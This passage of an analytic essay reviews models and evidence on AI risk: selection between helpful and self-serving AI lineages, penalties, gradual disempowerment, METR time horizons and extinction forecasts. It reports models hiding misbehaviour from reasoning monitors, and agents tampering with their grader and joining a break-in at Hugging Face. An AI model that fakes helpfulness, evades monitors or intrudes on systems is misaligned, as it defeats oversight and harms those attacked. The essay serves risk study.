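| 90% | 19 | 82 | **85** | 80 |

Helpful systems do best only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Selfishness remains profitable if the penalty is weaker, while a stronger penalty hurts helpful systems that evaluators misjudge and does no additional harm to selfish systems that pass as helpful.

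More accurate evaluation solves much of this problem. If evaluators misjudged only one system in twenty, helpful systems would do best even under a complete ban on systems judged self-serving. No penalty would work if the error rate were above about 27 percent. Penalties would also fail if faking took fewer resources than helping, because faking always succeeds in this model.

Faking and escape both happen in practice. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. Lo and Zhao also describe the OpenAI evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Much of what its roughly 1,200 agents did was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 joined the intrusion. Neither case shows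 how much faking or escaping disadvantages a system, which determines the safe range of penalties.

### What happens after control ends

Suppose the penalties work and nearly all AI systems are helpful when people lose control of the copying. If people then repair machines at random and offer no rewards, helping is again only a disadvantage. If that disadvantage shrinks helpful lineages by 5 percent per cycle relative to self-serving ones, and shocks are few, then after a human generation of 50 cycles they will have about 7.7 percent of their earlier relative size (0.95^50).

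How soon anyone would notice depends on how rare the self-serving lineages are at first. In the table, one machine in every thousand is self-serving at the start.

| Human generations after control ends | Self-serving share of machines |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 69% |

For a whole generation almost nothing seems to change. By the end of the third, most machines are self-serving.

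In an appendix, Lo and Zhao simulate a slower decline, in which people keep favouring helpful machines when making repairs. In three examples, the average share of aligned machines stayed at 87 percent or more during the first human generation, although competition pushed it towards 20, 38 and 48 percent in the long run. The share typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to come within five percentage points of those levels, which is 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,350 years.

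This weakens the model's more alarming results, because the race and most of the other calculations assume that machines adjust to new incentives at once. People might have centuries to correct a mistake, but a slow decline can also keep them from noticing it. In the example where cooperation ended at 20 percent, people needed 33 percent, and machines cooperated far more than that at first.

The most important factor is whether accurate rewards are in place before control ends. If they come later, helpful lineages have to grow back from whatever share they have left. Suppose a helpful lineage has shrunk to 1 percent of a rival's size and now grows half a percent faster per cycle. On average, it needs at least 920 cycles to catch up, or about 18 human generations.

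### Whether institutions can respond faster than the model assumes

People in the model adapt only through reproduction, while machines go through 25 to 120 cycles per human generation, which makes people look very slow. But people can also adapt by changing their laws. A legislature that can do this every two years has to keep up with only two to eight machine cycles between changes. OpenAI asked California for stricter rules in August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

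Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change their results. For instance, a tax-funded inspectorate would ease the free-rider problem that leads to human decline in their model. This is probably the best reason to be more hopeful than their results suggest.

Faster institutional change doesn't always help people, because institutions can abandon protections quickly too. The European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability three years after introducing it. An inspectorate can lose its funding or come under the influence of the companies it inspects.

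The assumption that self-serving machines harm people may also be wrong. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future*, a 2023 opinion piece, points out that bacteria survived the evolution of animals because new niches did not eliminate all the old ones. People need oxygen and organic food and machines do not, so machines might move into the solar system and leave the Earth to people. In the model, that would make the harm, and therefore the required share, very small. But machines on Earth also need land and energy, and the harm would be that small only if they did without both.

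### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without dying out. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary competition could cause this even if AI improved only gradually and no AI systems coordinated to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. Workers' pay has accounted for about 60 percent of US output for over a century, and consumers' spending accounts for about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues call the influence that comes from this dependence implicit alignment, and they think people underestimate it because nobody has ever seen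 a society without it.

AI could remove people's influence over companies and governments step by step. A company that replaces workers with cheaper AI can undercut one that keeps them. As wages fall, people can buy less, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to resist. People may also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace.

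Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people remain prosperous, perhaps through a basic income, but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In the absolute case, which could end in extinction, people struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

This argument gives dependence a larger role than Lo and Zhao do. In their view, dependence helps only if people reward the right machines. Both views can be right. An employer who mistreats skilled workers loses them, and a shop that ignores its customers loses their money, so ordinary trade rewards the right parties without anyone organising it. If people had no work or money to withhold, they would have to judge deliberately which machines to reward, which is much harder to sustain.

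Competition between countries could add to the pressure. An article in Scientific American describes two hypothetical states run by AI, where people no longer contribute to the economy. One state focuses on its citizens' pleasure, while the other spends less on them and more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger and may take over the first. The article concludes that people should try to stay economically relevant, but it offers no way to do so if machines become better at everything.

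*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a real gap, because advanced AI needs power stations, chip factories and a stable legal order, and institutions too decayed to serve people might also fail to maintain these. A collapse would stop the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though it could itself be a disaster.

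Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, disagrees about who would take power. He thinks the urgent conflict is among people, and that the owners of AI may be as dangerous as AI that escapes control. Once the owners no longer need workers or soldiers, they have no reason to support public education or a basic income. In the worst case, which he considers unlikely, they might see no reason for most other people to exist. He recommends strong competition policy to keep AI companies from becoming too powerful.

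In Carvalho's scenario, AI systems can be perfectly obedient and rewarded with perfect accuracy, but the few people who reward them want service only for themselves. Humanity would survive only as a small elite. Making AI easier to control would not solve this problem and could even strengthen that elite.

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. Their case is weakest on deliberate control, because voters who lose their jobs would still have the legal right to tax AI companies and could use it early to secure an income and a share of ownership. The central disagreement is whether they would keep that right for generations after governments stopped needing them, and no past society is similar enough to provide a close test.

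### How fast AI is becoming autonomous

Both arguments become urgent if AI will soon be able to do without people. The most widely used measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Most of METR's tasks involve software. Time horizons on the original set of tasks doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

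If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will go from 16 hours, the longest that METR's earlier tasks could measure reliably, to a full working year of 2,000 hours in about 28 months. This extrapolation assumes that each doubling is equally hard, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

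The rate of growth so far is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but one kind of error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the horizons double every four months, an error of that size would move the date of any milestone by only about five months.

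AI's performance on real work may be a bigger problem for the forecasts. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, for tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If OpenAI's internal horizon doubled every four months, it would take about 20 months to close the 33-fold gap, but Naam finds that it is growing more slowly than that.

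Part of the gap comes from the kind of task. METR's longer-running tests used well-defined tasks that a computer could score. Newsroom America reports that the November update added tasks that require judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimated progress on Anthropic's benchmark index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and thought AI had probably caused much of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

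None of these figures measures autonomy, which Lo and Zhao define as the capacity to keep running, recover and replicate without human help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can act alone. A system could write a year's worth of software and still depend on people to replace a burnt-out transformer. A direct test would have to measure how much of an AI system's operation could recover from a major failure without human help. Even partial recovery would matter, since machines in the earlier example lose the incentive to help once they are about a fifth as good at restoring themselves as people are.

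### Forecasts of extinction

Estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, found that between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent.

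Both sets of estimates predate the AI systems of 2026, and neither group had a tested model to work from. The superforecasters' record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a few years, so it is weak evidence of their accuracy over a century. AI researchers know the technology better but have no comparable record of forecasting its effects on society. The researchers' survey counted permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, while the tournament's figures cover only extinction, so someone who expected people to survive but lose power could have given a high estimate in the survey and a low one in the tournament.
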